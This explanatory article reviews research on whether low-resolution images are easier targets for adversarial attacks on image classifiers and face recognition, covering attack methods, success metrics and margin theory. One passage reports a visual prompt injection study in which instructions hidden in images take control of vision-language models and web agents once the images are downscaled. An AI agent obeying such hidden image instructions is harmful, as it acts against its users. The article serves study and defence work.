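# Whether low-resolution images are easier targets for adversarial attacks, and why

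## What low resolution means and how attacks are measured

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the classifier give a wrong answer while a person still sees the same picture. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the breakthrough in these attacks to 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to compute such changes for neural networks. Researchers have since asked what makes some models and images easier to attack than others, and resolution is one possible factor.

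Some experiments, chiefly on face recognition, find that attacks succeed more often on low-resolution images than on high-resolution ones. The usual explanation is that a low-resolution image carries less information, so the features a network computes from it separate the classes less well. In *Cross-Resolution Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, Massoli, Falchi and Amato (2020) reported higher success on faces reduced to 16 or 24 pixels than on sharper ones, and suggested that the loss of facial information makes the attacks easier. In a large controlled study, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (June 2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues found instead that attacks become easier as resolution rises. These findings conflict partly because "low resolution" covers at least three different situations.

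### Enlarged images, small-input networks and shrunk images

Most face recognition networks accept images of one fixed size, often 112 × 112 pixels according to *Cross-Quality LFW* (2021). A distant surveillance camera may capture a face only 16 pixels wide. Software then enlarges the image to the required size by interpolating between the existing pixels, so the network receives a full-sized but blurred face. Experimenters usually imitate this by downsampling a sharp photograph and upsampling it again, although *Cross-Quality LFW* notes that real low-resolution images differ from these synthetic ones. Massoli and colleagues, for example, reduced faces to 16, 24, 64 or 256 pixels on the shortest side, resized them all to 256, and cropped them to 224 × 224. With three colour values per pixel, the network received 150,528 numbers for every image, regardless of how far the face had been reduced.

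A small-input network is trained and run on small images, such as those in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 32 × 32 pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained separate networks on the same photographs at 64 × 64, 128 × 128, 256 × 256 and 400 × 400 pixels. A colour image has 12,288 values at the smallest of these sizes and 480,000 at the largest. The learned weights change along with the image size, so comparing two resolutions also means comparing two different networks.

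Photographs are usually larger than a model's input, so systems routinely shrink them first, which allows a separate kind of attack. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) describes image-scaling attacks, in which the attacker slightly alters a large image so that it still looks like the original but its shrunken copy closely resembles a different image the attacker has chosen. This works because scaling routines give some pixels more weight than others. If a routine kept one pixel from each 8 × 8 block, an attacker would need to control only one pixel in 64. Vision-language models, which read images and text together, are vulnerable to a similar attack. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026), instructions hidden in 512 × 512 images took effect mainly when the image shrank to 64 × 64, and average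 success fell by 41 percentage points at 128 × 128.

That seems to strongly support the claim that low resolution helps the attacker, but it has little to do with the usual explanation. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that an image-scaling attack does not depend on the model or its features. Shrinking the image turns it into a clean picture of the wrong thing before it reaches the model, so even a network with perfectly separated classes would fail in the same way.

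Lowering an image's resolution can change two quantities. *Image detail* is how much information about the scene the image holds, and *input size* is the number of pixel values the attacker can change. Enlarging a blurred face raises the input size without adding detail. Massoli and colleagues therefore varied detail while holding input size fixed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe earlier work that did the opposite, replacing every pixel in the handwritten digits of the MNIST test set with a square block of identical copies. Doubling each side of a 28 × 28 digit this way increases the input from 784 values to 3,136 without making the digit easier to read. Training new networks on downsampled photographs lowers both detail and input size, so an experiment of this kind can show that small images are harder to attack but not which of the two changes is responsible.

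### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A result about attacks means little without a description of the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say this description should cover the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular wrong answer. In face recognition, an untargeted attacker tries to avoid being recognised and a targeted attacker tries to pass as a specific other person, which is normally harder.

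A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute exactly how its output responds to each pixel. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most send images to the model and read its answers. Vassilev and colleagues describe a range of gray-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. White-box tests are usually used to measure a model's weaknesses because they approximate the worst case.

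Capability, for images, generally means a limit on the size of the change. Write x for the original image as a list of n pixel values between 0 and 1, x′ for the attacked image, and δ = x′ − x for the perturbation. Four measures of its size recur in the literature:

- ℓ0 = the number of positions i where δᵢ ≠ 0
- ℓ2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
- ℓ∞ = the largest |δᵢ|
- MSE (mean squared error) = (δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) / n, which equals the square of ℓ2 divided by n

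These measures can differ sharply on which of two changes is bigger. In a 64 × 64 colour image, where n = 12,288, shifting every value by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ of 0.01, an ℓ0 of 12,288 and an ℓ2 of about 1.1. Switching a single value from 0 to 1 gives an ℓ∞ of 1, an ℓ0 of 1 and an ℓ2 of 1. The two changes are about the same size by ℓ2 and MSE, but the single switch is a hundred times larger by ℓ∞ and thousands of times smaller by ℓ0.

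The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under the experimenter's chosen distance measure. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real threats poorly, since a real attacker has no reason to stay within an ℓ2 limit. They defend the budgets as a minimum standard because a model that fails under these limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

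### The main families of attack

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish two attack strategies. The attacker can set a limit on how much the image may change and disrupt the model as much as possible within it, or look for the smallest change that fools the model.

Gradient attacks follow the fixed-budget strategy. Training gives every classifier a loss, a number that grows as its answer gets worse, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows which way to push each value to make the answer worse still. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving every pixel value by ε in the harmful direction:

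x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point near the image and takes many small steps. If a step takes the image outside the perturbation budget, PGD moves it back inside before the next step. It is slower than a single-step attack but much stronger.

Minimum-distortion attacks instead look for the smallest change that achieves the attacker's goal. DeepFool treats the network as locally linear, uses that approximation to estimate where the nearest class boundary lies, and moves the image there. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises c · f(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖₂², where f falls as the attack gets closer to its goal and the second term is the squared ℓ2 size of the change. A search over the constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The elastic-net attack (EAD) adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes, which favours perturbations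 that leave many pixels unchanged. Without that penalty, it reduces to Carlini–Wagner.

Sparse attacks take the same idea further by altering only a few pixels. The Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA) computes how strongly each pixel influences the class scores, then changes the pixels most useful to the attack, possibly by a lot.

Face recognition needs a different approach because deployed systems seldom use class scores. Instead, they compute an embedding, a vector of features, for each face and compare it with stored ones. An embedding attack targets this vector directly. In the version Massoli and colleagues used, the attacker searches within an ℓ∞ budget of the original for an image whose embedding is as close as possible to that of a chosen picture of someone else.

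All of these need white-box access. Query-based attacks work without it by sending the model many slightly different images and learning from its outputs. Some estimate the gradient from the model's scores, while others see only the final label and search along the boundary between two classes. To use fewer queries, an attacker may search for a coarse pattern, say 50 × 50, and stretch it over a 224 × 224 image. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) calls this a "low-resolution attack", but the attacked image is at full resolution and only the perturbation is coarse. Transfer attacks compute the perturbation on a substitute model, without querying the target, and rely on the tendency of different networks to share weaknesses.

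### Success rate, robust accuracy and minimum distortion

With the attack and the budget fixed, there are still several ways to report how it went. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the model classifies correctly. For an untargeted attack, the attack success rate is usually

images correct before the attack and wrong after it / images correct before the attack

and robust accuracy is

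images still correct after the attack / all test images

Images that the model misread from the start count against robust accuracy and do not enter the success rate. If they stay wrong under attack, one line connects the two:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

*RobustBlack* (2024) prefers the success rate for comparing models, because robust accuracy mixes a model's resistance to attack with its accuracy before the attack. That is reasonable if the goal is to measure resistance, but someone deciding whether to install the system may care more about robust accuracy, since it measures how many images the system still gets right under attack.

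The choice of measure matters when resolution varies, because clean accuracy falls as images lose detail. *Susceptibility to Image Resolution in Face Recognition and Training Strategies* (2021) found that accuracy at judging whether two photographs show the same person dropped from 99.23% to almost 55% when the faces shrank to 5 × 5 pixels. Guessing would score 50% on a set split evenly between matching and non-matching pairs.

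Consider an invented example, with 100 images tested at two resolutions.

| Invented figures | Correct before attack | Correct after attack | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High resolution | 95 | 38 | 57/95 = 60% | 38% |
| Low resolution | 60 | 27 | 33/60 = 55% | 27% |

The low-resolution images are slightly harder to attack as measured by success rate, but the low-resolution system does much worse on robust accuracy. Something similar happens with real networks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues observe that their small-input models have lower clean accuracy but take much larger perturbations to break, so the high-resolution models may still classify more images correctly under very small perturbations.

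Carlini and colleagues note that papers also differ on whether the original image must be classified correctly before an attack on it can count. In the invented example, an experimenter who counted every image that ended up misclassified, whether or not the attack caused the error, would report 62% for high resolution and 73% for low, and would conclude that low-resolution images are the easier targets. For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues divide by all the test images rather than only the correctly classified ones, so targeted and untargeted rates from the same benchmark have different denominators.

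A selection effect also biases the success rate. In the invented example, the rate covers 95 images at high resolution and 60 at low resolution, and the missing images are unlikely to be a random sample. A face that a network can still recognise through heavy blur probably had a large margin before blurring, meaning that the score of the correct class was far above that of its nearest rival. Borderline images drop out once they are blurred. The low-resolution success rate therefore covers mainly the images that were easiest to classify, which tend to be the hardest to attack, and this makes low-resolution images look harder to attack than they are.

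It can reverse a conclusion. Suppose that the 60 images recognised at low resolution are all among the 95 recognised at high resolution, and that the 57 successful attacks at high resolution included all 35 of the others. Then the attack broke only 22 of the 60 shared images at high resolution, or 37%, against 55% at low resolution. The table appeared to show that blur protects images slightly, but it made attacks on the shared images considerably more likely to work. The obvious remedy is to compare only images that the model classifies correctly at every resolution, although the result may not hold for harder images.

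Minimum distortion is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the attack succeed on a given image, and experimenters report its median or another percentile. The success rate at a budget ε is the share of images whose minimum distortion is no more than ε. Dong and colleagues argue for plotting that share against ε and reporting the whole curve, because the ranking of two defences can change as the budget grows. A single badly chosen budget may also fail to show any difference. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a normally trained model classified none of 10,000 images correctly under PGD at ε = 0.1 or 0.2. If two resolutions both scored zero, that result could not rank them. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) avoids this by choosing ε for each model so that the best attack leaves accuracy near 50%. This suits a comparison of attacks but would hide the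 difference that a comparison of resolutions is meant to measure. Minimum distortion has no such floor, but it is still subject to the selection effect if the experimenter computes it only over images that were classified correctly before the attack.

All three measures also depend on how thoroughly the attacker searches. Finding the best possible perturbation is generally intractable, so an experiment reports only what a particular attack found. The true robust accuracy may be lower, and the true minimum distortion may be smaller. This could bias a comparison between resolutions if the search gets harder as the number of pixels grows. For example, *GreedyPixel* (2025), a query-based attack, approached 100% success even at higher resolutions with unlimited queries, but with a fixed number of queries it succeeded less often on higher-resolution images.

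## How lost detail can bring an image closer to the decision boundary

The usual explanation for why low-resolution images might be easier targets is a chain of five claims:

1. Downsampling removes the finest patterns in an image.
2. No later processing can restore what those patterns revealed about the class.
3. The network therefore gives images of different classes more similar embeddings.
4. The margin of the correct class shrinks.
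5. A smaller perturbation is then enough to push the image across the decision boundary, where two classes have equal scores.

Liang, Liu and Pun (2026) give a short version of this argument in *OTI*, a study of which photographs are easiest to attack. They write that shrinking the object in a photograph leaves less information for telling classes apart and moves the image towards the decision boundary, and that blurring does the same by removing high-frequency components. They illustrate this movement with a diagram but do not measure it. The claims about lost information are close to mathematical certainties, but concluding from a smaller margin that a smaller perturbation is enough for an attack requires an extra premise.

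### What downsampling removes

An image can be broken down into light-and-dark waves, from broad shading to fine texture. A row of 16 pixels can hold at most eight full cycles of light and dark, so a face reduced to 16 pixels across loses every finer pattern. In *Susceptibility to Image Resolution in Face Recognition*, Knoche, Hörmann and Rigoll subtracted blurred faces from their sharp originals across five datasets and found the largest differences around the eyes, nose and mouth.

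The data-processing inequality is the formal version of the claim that later processing cannot restore what was lost. Let y be the class of an image, x the image, and z anything computed from x without further access to y. Then

I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In words, processing an image cannot increase what it reveals about its class. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove a matching result for errors when there are two classes: the best possible classifier working from z makes at least as many errors as the best possible classifier working from x.

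The inequality applies twice to an image that someone shrinks to s and then enlarges to z:

I(x, y) ≥ I(s, y) ≥ I(z, y)

This also applies to super-resolution, in which a trained network turns a blurred image into a plausible sharp one. The network has learned what faces generally look like, but its only information about a particular face is the blurred image. Several sharp faces fit the same blurred one, as *DArFace* (Gulshad and Aldahlawi, 2025) points out, and the network produces only one of them.

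Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues, in *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, tested this on TinyFace, a collection of faces originally captured at low resolution. With ordinary resizing, a recognition network ranked the right person first 71.08% of the time. With a learned super-resolution stage and a second adapting stage in front of the same network, the best result was 64.70%. The inequality rules out a gain in information, but it does not predict a drop in accuracy of that size.

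The inequality is also too weak to support the explanation. Its two sides can be equal, so losing detail unrelated to the class does no harm. It also applies to the best possible classifier, which no real network is. Removing detail can help a real network. In the model that Turgeman and Tirer analyse, for any finite number of training examples, some form of processing lowers the error because it discards variation unrelated to the class and leaves the classifier less to learn.

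An image can move closer to the decision boundary without losing any information about its class. Suppose a classifier uses a single number from each image. That number averages −1 for cats and +1 for dogs, with the same bell-shaped spread for each, and the boundary is at 0. This is a one-dimensional version of Turgeman and Tirer's model. Halving every number halves each image's distance from the boundary but loses no information, since doubling would undo it.

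Suppose instead that noise raises the standard deviation from 0.5 to 1. Clean accuracy falls from 98% to 84%, although the average dog is still at +1. An attacker who can shift the number by 0.5 succeeds on 14% of the correctly classified images before the noise and 18% after it. An attacker who can shift it by 1.5 succeeds on 84% before and 63% after. This loss of information helps the weaker attacker and hinders the stronger one because the noise moves some images close to the boundary and others further away.

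### Missing information or unfamiliar images

Networks get worse at telling classes apart when images lose detail. The fall to almost 55% that Knoche and colleagues measured on 5 × 5 faces is an extreme case. The blurred faces might no longer have contained enough information to identify anyone. But the network had trained on sharp faces, so the blurred ones might instead have contained that information in a form it had never learned to use.

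Training on low-resolution images helps to separate information that is lost from information that remains but goes unused. When Knoche and colleagues trained networks on faces at several resolutions, accuracy at 5 × 5 pixels rose from 54.65% to between 71.53% and 76.78%, depending on the method. The extra accuracy must have come from information that was still in the images but that the network trained on sharp images had missed. At 16 pixels, a network trained for that resolution reached 98.17% on the same test set, so a face that size evidently keeps most of what is needed to judge whether two photographs show the same person.

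Nishikawa (2026), in *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification*, found a similar pattern with six species of birds of prey, using 14 resolutions, six network designs and 30 training runs of each combination. ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, classified 92.13% of images correctly at 224 × 224 pixels. Its accuracy fell to 23.91% when the images were reduced to 16 × 16 and enlarged again, not far above the 16.67% expected from guessing. A ResNet50 trained directly on 16 × 16 images reached 71.69%, so retraining recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy. Nishikawa cautions that the retrained network also receives far fewer pixels, so training is not the only difference, but the result still shows that much of the information about species survived the reduction.

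The drop in accuracy also varies between networks given the same degraded images. ResNet50 needed at least 128 pixels of detail per side to stay within five percentage points of its full-resolution accuracy, while DINOv2-L, a much larger network first trained on unlabelled images, needed only 48. At 32 pixels, retraining lowered DINOv2-L's accuracy by 4.2 points, perhaps by damaging what the network had already learned, though Nishikawa did not test that.

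Gulshad and Aldahlawi attribute the poor results on low-quality faces mainly to the gap between sharp training images and poor test images, but add that many such faces also lack visual information. If margins shrink because the images are unfamiliar, cross-resolution training should widen them again, and low resolution would be a weakness of particular networks rather than of the images. Training cannot restore margins that shrink because the information is gone. Attacking a network trained only on sharp images does not show which cause is responsible.

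### Where a network places blurred faces

The claim about embeddings is easy to check in face recognition. Knoche and colleagues measured the cosine distance between pairs of embeddings, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. For sharp photographs, the distance averaged about 0.3 between two pictures of the same person and 1.0 between pictures of different people, and a threshold of about 0.6 separated the two groups well.

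Above 60 pixels of detail, the averages barely moved. Between 60 and 20 pixels, pictures of the same person moved apart and pictures of different people moved slightly closer, as the explanation predicts. Below 20 pixels, the network placed all the blurred faces close together and far from the sharp ones. As a result, blurred pictures of two different people look like a match, and a blurred and a sharp picture of the same person look like a mismatch. *Probabilistic Face Embeddings* (2019) had already identified both kinds of error.

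Mixed pairs, with one sharp face and one blurred, can therefore do worse than pairs in which both faces are blurred. This happens only at very low resolution. With milder blur, mixed pairs were more accurate in Knoche and colleagues' experiments, and on AgeDB, a test set with large age gaps between pictures, they were more accurate at every resolution. Luevano and colleagues found the same difference between test sets with another network trained on sharp faces, which they tested at 56, 28, 14 and 7 pixels. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a common test set, mixed pairs averaged 82.21% and equally blurred pairs 84.83%. On AgeDB, mixed pairs averaged 76.76% and equally blurred pairs 72.60%.

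*Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* (2021) complicates the idea that lost detail moves images towards a decision boundary. It reports that as faces become unrecognisable, their embeddings gather in a separate cluster rather than spreading out along the boundaries between identities. In *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation*, Chai, Ng and colleagues (2023) likewise found that a network trained on sharp faces placed hard-to-recognise low-resolution faces close to the cluster of unrecognisable ones.

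Whether this helps an attacker should depend on the attacker's goal and on the stored photograph. Blur helps someone who wants to avoid matching a sharp photograph of themselves, because it has already moved their face's embedding away from that photograph's. Someone who wants to match a sharp photograph of another person may start further from a match. If the stored photograph is also blurred, the two embeddings are close before the attack begins. It is therefore too simple to say that heavy blur moves a face closer to the boundary.

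A network whose embeddings are closer together is not necessarily easier to attack, because the same pixel change might also move its embeddings less. One of Knoche and colleagues' training methods pulled together the embeddings of sharp and blurred versions of a face, which had the side effect of shrinking all distances to about 0.1 or less. These distances were several times smaller than the original network's, but the retrained network still classified 97.40% of sharp pairs correctly.

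### Why a smaller margin is not enough

The accuracy figures show that margins shrink for many images. An image that a network classifies correctly when sharp but misclassifies when blurred has gone from a positive margin to a negative one. But attack success rates usually exclude those images, and accuracy figures give no direct evidence about the margins of the remaining images.

Frehr, Pontoppidan and colleagues (2026), in *On What We Can Learn from Low-Resolution Data*, use a decomposition that helps here. They write a high-resolution input as its low-resolution version plus a residual, x_h = x_l + x_r, where x_r is the detail that downsampling removes. Their interest is in how much each version contributes to training, and they find that it depends both on the discarded detail and on how sensitive the loss is to that detail. The same reasoning applies to the margin. If m is the margin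 and g its gradient at the blurred image, then

m(x_h) − m(x_l) ≈ g · x_r

So blurring lowers the margin when the lost detail supported the correct class, leaves it unchanged when the network did not use that detail, and raises it when the detail supported another class. The approximation is rough for heavy blur because x_r is then large.

The margin also does not determine how large a perturbation has to be. Gradient attacks treat the loss as locally linear, as *Foolbox* (2017), a software library of attacks, describes. Applying the same approximation to the margin gives

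m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + g · δ

where g is now the gradient at whichever image x is under attack. The attack succeeds once the right-hand side reaches zero, so it needs g · δ ≤ −m(x). For a perturbation of size ‖δ‖ₚ, the most negative value that g · δ can take is −‖δ‖ₚ × ‖g‖_q, where q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. The second factor is called the dual norm of the gradient. Setting the two equal gives the estimate

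minimum distortion ≈ m(x) / ‖g‖_q

For an ℓ2 budget, the dual norm is the ordinary length of the gradient. For an ℓ∞ budget, it is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, because the attacker can change every pixel value by the full ε. The best perturbation is then −ε · sign(g), which has the same form as the FGSM step.

*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) gives the same ratio for the distance between an embedding and a class boundary. The ratio is exact in embedding space because the last layer of a typical classifier is linear. In pixel space it is only an estimate, because the gradient changes as the pixels change and pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. With more than two classes, the attacker computes the ratio for each rival class and takes the smallest, which does not always belong to the rival with the closest score.

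An invented example shows how much the gradient matters.

| Invented image | Margin | Dual norm of gradient | Estimated minimum distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 4 | 2 | 4/2 = 2 |
| Blurred, same sensitivity | 1 | 2 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Blurred, lower sensitivity | 1 | 0.4 | 1/0.4 = 2.5 |

Both blurred images have lost three quarters of the margin. The one whose sensitivity stayed the same is four times easier to attack than the sharp image, and the other is slightly harder. With a budget of 1, the attack would work only on the easier one.

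Blur makes an image an easier target only if it shrinks the margin by a larger factor than it shrinks the gradient. In the example, the margin fell by a factor of four, so the gradient norm would have to stay above 0.5. The usual explanation gives a reason for the margin to shrink but doesn't address the gradient. It works only if the gradient shrinks by a smaller factor, if at all, and losing information doesn't guarantee that. The gradient could shrink a lot if, for instance, the fine detail was what made the network easy to fool.

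Comparing separately trained networks by margin alone is especially risky. Multiplying every class score by ten changes no decisions. It makes every margin and every gradient ten times larger, so the minimum distortion stays the same. A network trained on small images could therefore have smaller margins than one trained on large images only because its scores use a different scale.

### Predicting which images are easiest to attack

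Ngnawé and colleagues tested whether margin predicts which images are vulnerable, using adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. They estimated each image's minimum distortion with an attack, then compared the ranking by distortion with the ranking by margin. The two rankings agreed closely for most networks, with a correlation of up to 0.86, where 1 would mean the same order. Sensitivity presumably varies too little within these networks to change the ranking much. But two of the CIFAR-10 networks had a much weaker correlation, so adversarial training does not guarantee that margin predicts vulnerability well.

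Ngnawé and colleagues also show why a general limit on sensitivity does not guarantee that images with smaller margins are easier to attack. If the margin can never change faster than L per unit of perturbation, an image with margin m needs a distortion of at least m/L to be misclassified. This is only a lower bound, so an image with a small margin may still be harder to attack than one with a larger margin if its margin changes much more slowly than L.

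The result does not carry over easily to ordinary networks. Ngnawé and colleagues note that differences in minimum distortion may mean little when almost every image is vulnerable to a tiny perturbation. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) similarly treats distance to the boundary as informative only for adversarially trained models. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a smaller margin means an easier target when a network was trained without attacked images.

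Confidence, which is closely related to the margin, is also an incomplete predictor of vulnerability. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) lists it as a simple way to predict which inputs are vulnerable, along with entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability across the classes. But in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) trained a network to predict vulnerability directly from examples, and it beat methods based on such uncertainty scores, especially at finding inputs that were hard to attack. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) derives the combined criterion for text, showing that, in a linear approximation, a paraphrase can change a model's answer only if the budget times the sensitivity exceeds the margin.

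Gradient size has its own problem as a predictor. Liang and colleagues describe an earlier measure based on the share of pixels at which the gradient of the loss is close to zero. The gradient of the loss mixes sensitivity with margin, however. For a two-class network with the standard cross-entropy loss, it has the size

‖gradient of the loss‖ = ‖g‖ / (1 + eᵐ)

so it can be small because the network is insensitive or because the margin is large. In the invented example, the three values are about 0.04 for the sharp image, 0.54 for the blurred image with the same sensitivity and 0.11 for the one with lower sensitivity. Anyone who took a small loss gradient as a sign of safety would pick the sharp image as the hardest target, although the less sensitive blurred image needs a larger perturbation.

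Liang and colleagues score each photograph without a model, using the strength of the edges and texture within its main object, so small or smooth objects get low scores. They took the lowest-scoring 10% of 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and ran transfer attacks on them. The average success rate was 13.39% higher than for photographs chosen at random, and 12.24% higher against adversarially trained networks.

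Of these results, this one comes closest to showing that less detail makes attacks easier, but it compares different photographs rather than sharp and blurred copies of the same one. Liang and colleagues also calculate the success rate over all images, including any that the target network misclassified before the attack. They argue that images with small objects and weak texture are harder to classify, so some of the extra successes may be ordinary mistakes. A separate test of query-based attacks partly addresses this concern, because low-scoring photographs also tended to need smaller perturbations. Liang and colleagues offer a second explanation for their results, that strong texture helps an image withstand the fine patterns in adversarial perturbations. They measured neither margins nor gradients, so their experiments don't establish which explanation is right.

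## Attack success on faces at four resolutions

A fairer test is to attack sharp and blurred copies of the same photographs. Massoli and colleagues did this with faces in 2020, and believed theirs was the first study of adversarial attacks on face recognition across resolutions. Their study remains the main direct evidence that low-resolution images are easier targets.

### How the experiment varied detail

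The faces came from VGGFace2, a collection of about 3.3 million photographs. Massoli and colleagues picked 100 people at random from its training set and took ten correctly classified photographs of each. They copied these 1,000 photographs at all four resolutions and gave every copy the same 224 × 224 input size. They attacked two networks with the same architecture. The base network was trained on VGGFace2 photographs at their ordinary resolution, while the other also had cross-resolution training on blurred copies.

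In this design, input size stays fixed only if the attacker alters the enlarged image, and Massoli and colleagues don't say outright where they add the perturbation. They ran most of their attacks with the Foolbox library, whose documentation page *Gradient-based attacks* describes attacks on inputs in the shape the model expects. That would be the enlarged image, with its 150,528 values. If the attacker had instead altered a 16-by-16-pixel copy before enlargement, only 768 values could have been changed, and input size would have varied along with detail.

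Because the input size and weights are fixed, neither the number of input pixels nor a difference between networks can explain why one resolution is easier to attack than another. A limit on ℓ2, ℓ∞ or MSE also means the same thing at all four resolutions. However, the attacker must be able to alter the image after software has enlarged it, and can then add fine patterns that a 16-pixel camera could never have recorded. Someone trying to fool a distant camera with make-up or patterned glasses doesn't have that access.

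The four resolution labels also overstate how much detail the network received. Cropping the resized images from 256 to 224 pixels keeps seven eighths of each side, so the blurriest faces had about 14 pixels of detail across. *Cross-Resolution Learning for Face Recognition* (Massoli, Amato and Falchi, 2019) gives the average size of a VGGFace2 training photograph as about 137 × 180 pixels. Many of the "256-pixel" faces were therefore probably enlargements too, and for an average photograph the step from 64 to 256 roughly doubled the detail instead of quadrupling it.

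### Success rates against the classifier

Most of the attacks aimed to make the network's classification layer misidentify the person. The table shows the percentage that succeeded against the base network.

| Attack on the base network | 16 pixels | 24 pixels | 64 pixels | 256 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA, step 0.1 | 76.1 | 61.8 | 25.5 | 11.5 |
| JSMA, step 0.3 | 96.6 | 92.5 | 75.7 | 61.2 |
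| JSMA, step 0.5 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 10 iterations | 82.9 | 72.9 | 45.9 | 32.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 100 iterations | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| EAD, penalty 1, 10 iterations | 83.4 | 85.1 | 50.2 | 27.9 |
| EAD, penalty 1, 100 iterations | 98.5 | 99.8 | 98.7 | 91.0 |
| EAD, penalty 0.1, 10 iterations | 95.7 | 98.2 | 94.5 | 87.0 |
| EAD, penalty 0.1, 100 iterations | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

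JSMA's step is the size of each change to a pixel value, as a share of the full range. EAD's penalty is the weight on the sum of the absolute changes.

For JSMA and the ten-iteration Carlini–Wagner attack, success fell with each increase in resolution. The weakest JSMA setting worked more than six times as often at 16 pixels as at 256. Each EAD setting that fell short of 100% success instead did best at 24 pixels. The gap between 83.4% and 85.1% could be chance in a sample of 1,000, but chance is a less likely explanation for the other two. With a penalty of 0.1 and ten iterations, EAD failed on 43 faces at 16 pixels and only 18 at 24. Massoli and colleagues claim only that success falls on average as resolution rises, and their figures support that.

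With 100 iterations, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on every face at every resolution, so its success rate cannot show which images were easier to attack. The trend with resolution appears only in attacks that were limited in some way, so it may partly reflect how much effort the attacker made.

Ten iterations is very few. Foolbox runs the Carlini–Wagner attack for 1,000 by default, with a warning that too few will give poor results. The low success on sharp faces could mean that these faces need larger perturbations, or only that the search needs more iterations to find perturbations of the same size.

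Rough arithmetic suggests that perturbation size played a part. Foolbox's version of the attack uses the Adam optimiser, which moves each variable by roughly the learning rate at every iteration. At the default learning rate of 0.005, ten iterations can shift a pixel value by only about 2.5% of its range, compared with about 25% for 100 iterations. If Massoli and colleagues kept that default, the iteration limit also loosely limited the perturbation size, and the attack succeeded on more blurred faces than sharp ones within that limit. The same applies to JSMA if each iteration changes one pixel value, because 1,000 iterations could then change at most 0.7% of the values.

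The paper doesn't report the average size of the perturbations. Carlini–Wagner and EAD both look for the smallest change that works, so the averages in the rows with 100% attack success would show whether blurred faces needed smaller changes.

The network's ordinary mistakes may also have inflated the success rates at 16 pixels. According to Foolbox's *FAQ*, if the model already misclassifies an image, the library returns it unchanged as an adversarial example at distance 0, without attacking it. Massoli and colleagues started from correctly classified photographs, but they don't say whether the network still classified them correctly after blurring. In a separate identification test without attacks, the base network matched only 79.5% of the 16-pixel faces to the right person, compared with 99.9% at 256 pixels.

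If the other 20.5% all counted as successes, removing them would lower the weakest JSMA rate at 16 pixels from 76.1% to about 70%, and the ten-iteration Carlini–Wagner rate from 82.9% to about 78%. Both would remain far above the rates for sharp faces. This correction is probably too large, since the identification test didn't use the classification layer. It also applies only if the attacks were untargeted, which is unclear from the paper.

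### Attacking the embedding

In symbols, with φ for the network's embedding and g for the picture of someone else that guides the search, the embedding attack looks for the x′ that minimises

‖φ(x′) − φ(g)‖₂² subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ < ε

Massoli and colleagues compared each attempt with a gallery containing one template per person, the average embedding of that person's photographs. They kept the gallery at its original resolution and stopped the search as soon as the nearest template belonged to the intended person.

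The same group had already attacked this base network using ordinary photographs and a gallery of 500 people in *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (Massoli, Carrara and colleagues, 2019). The targeted attack succeeded on 95.6% of faces at ε = 5, apparently on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and on 96.3% at ε = 10. The untargeted attack reached 96.8%. Raising ε to 10 barely helped because the attack made little use of the higher limit, and 84.7% of pixels still changed by less than 5.

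They also tested why attacks that fool a classifier often fail against a system that compares embeddings. A classifier attack succeeds once the wrong class scores highest, even if the embedding is still far from other pictures of that class. In an impersonation test on pairs of photographs of different people, the targeted embedding attack at ε = 5 raised the share of pairs that the system accepted as the same person from 4.0% to 92.8%. The targeted Carlini–Wagner attack lowered that share from 50.5% to 34.9%. Massoli and colleagues call its behaviour in this test unpredictable, and don't explain why the system accepted half the pairs in that group before the attack.

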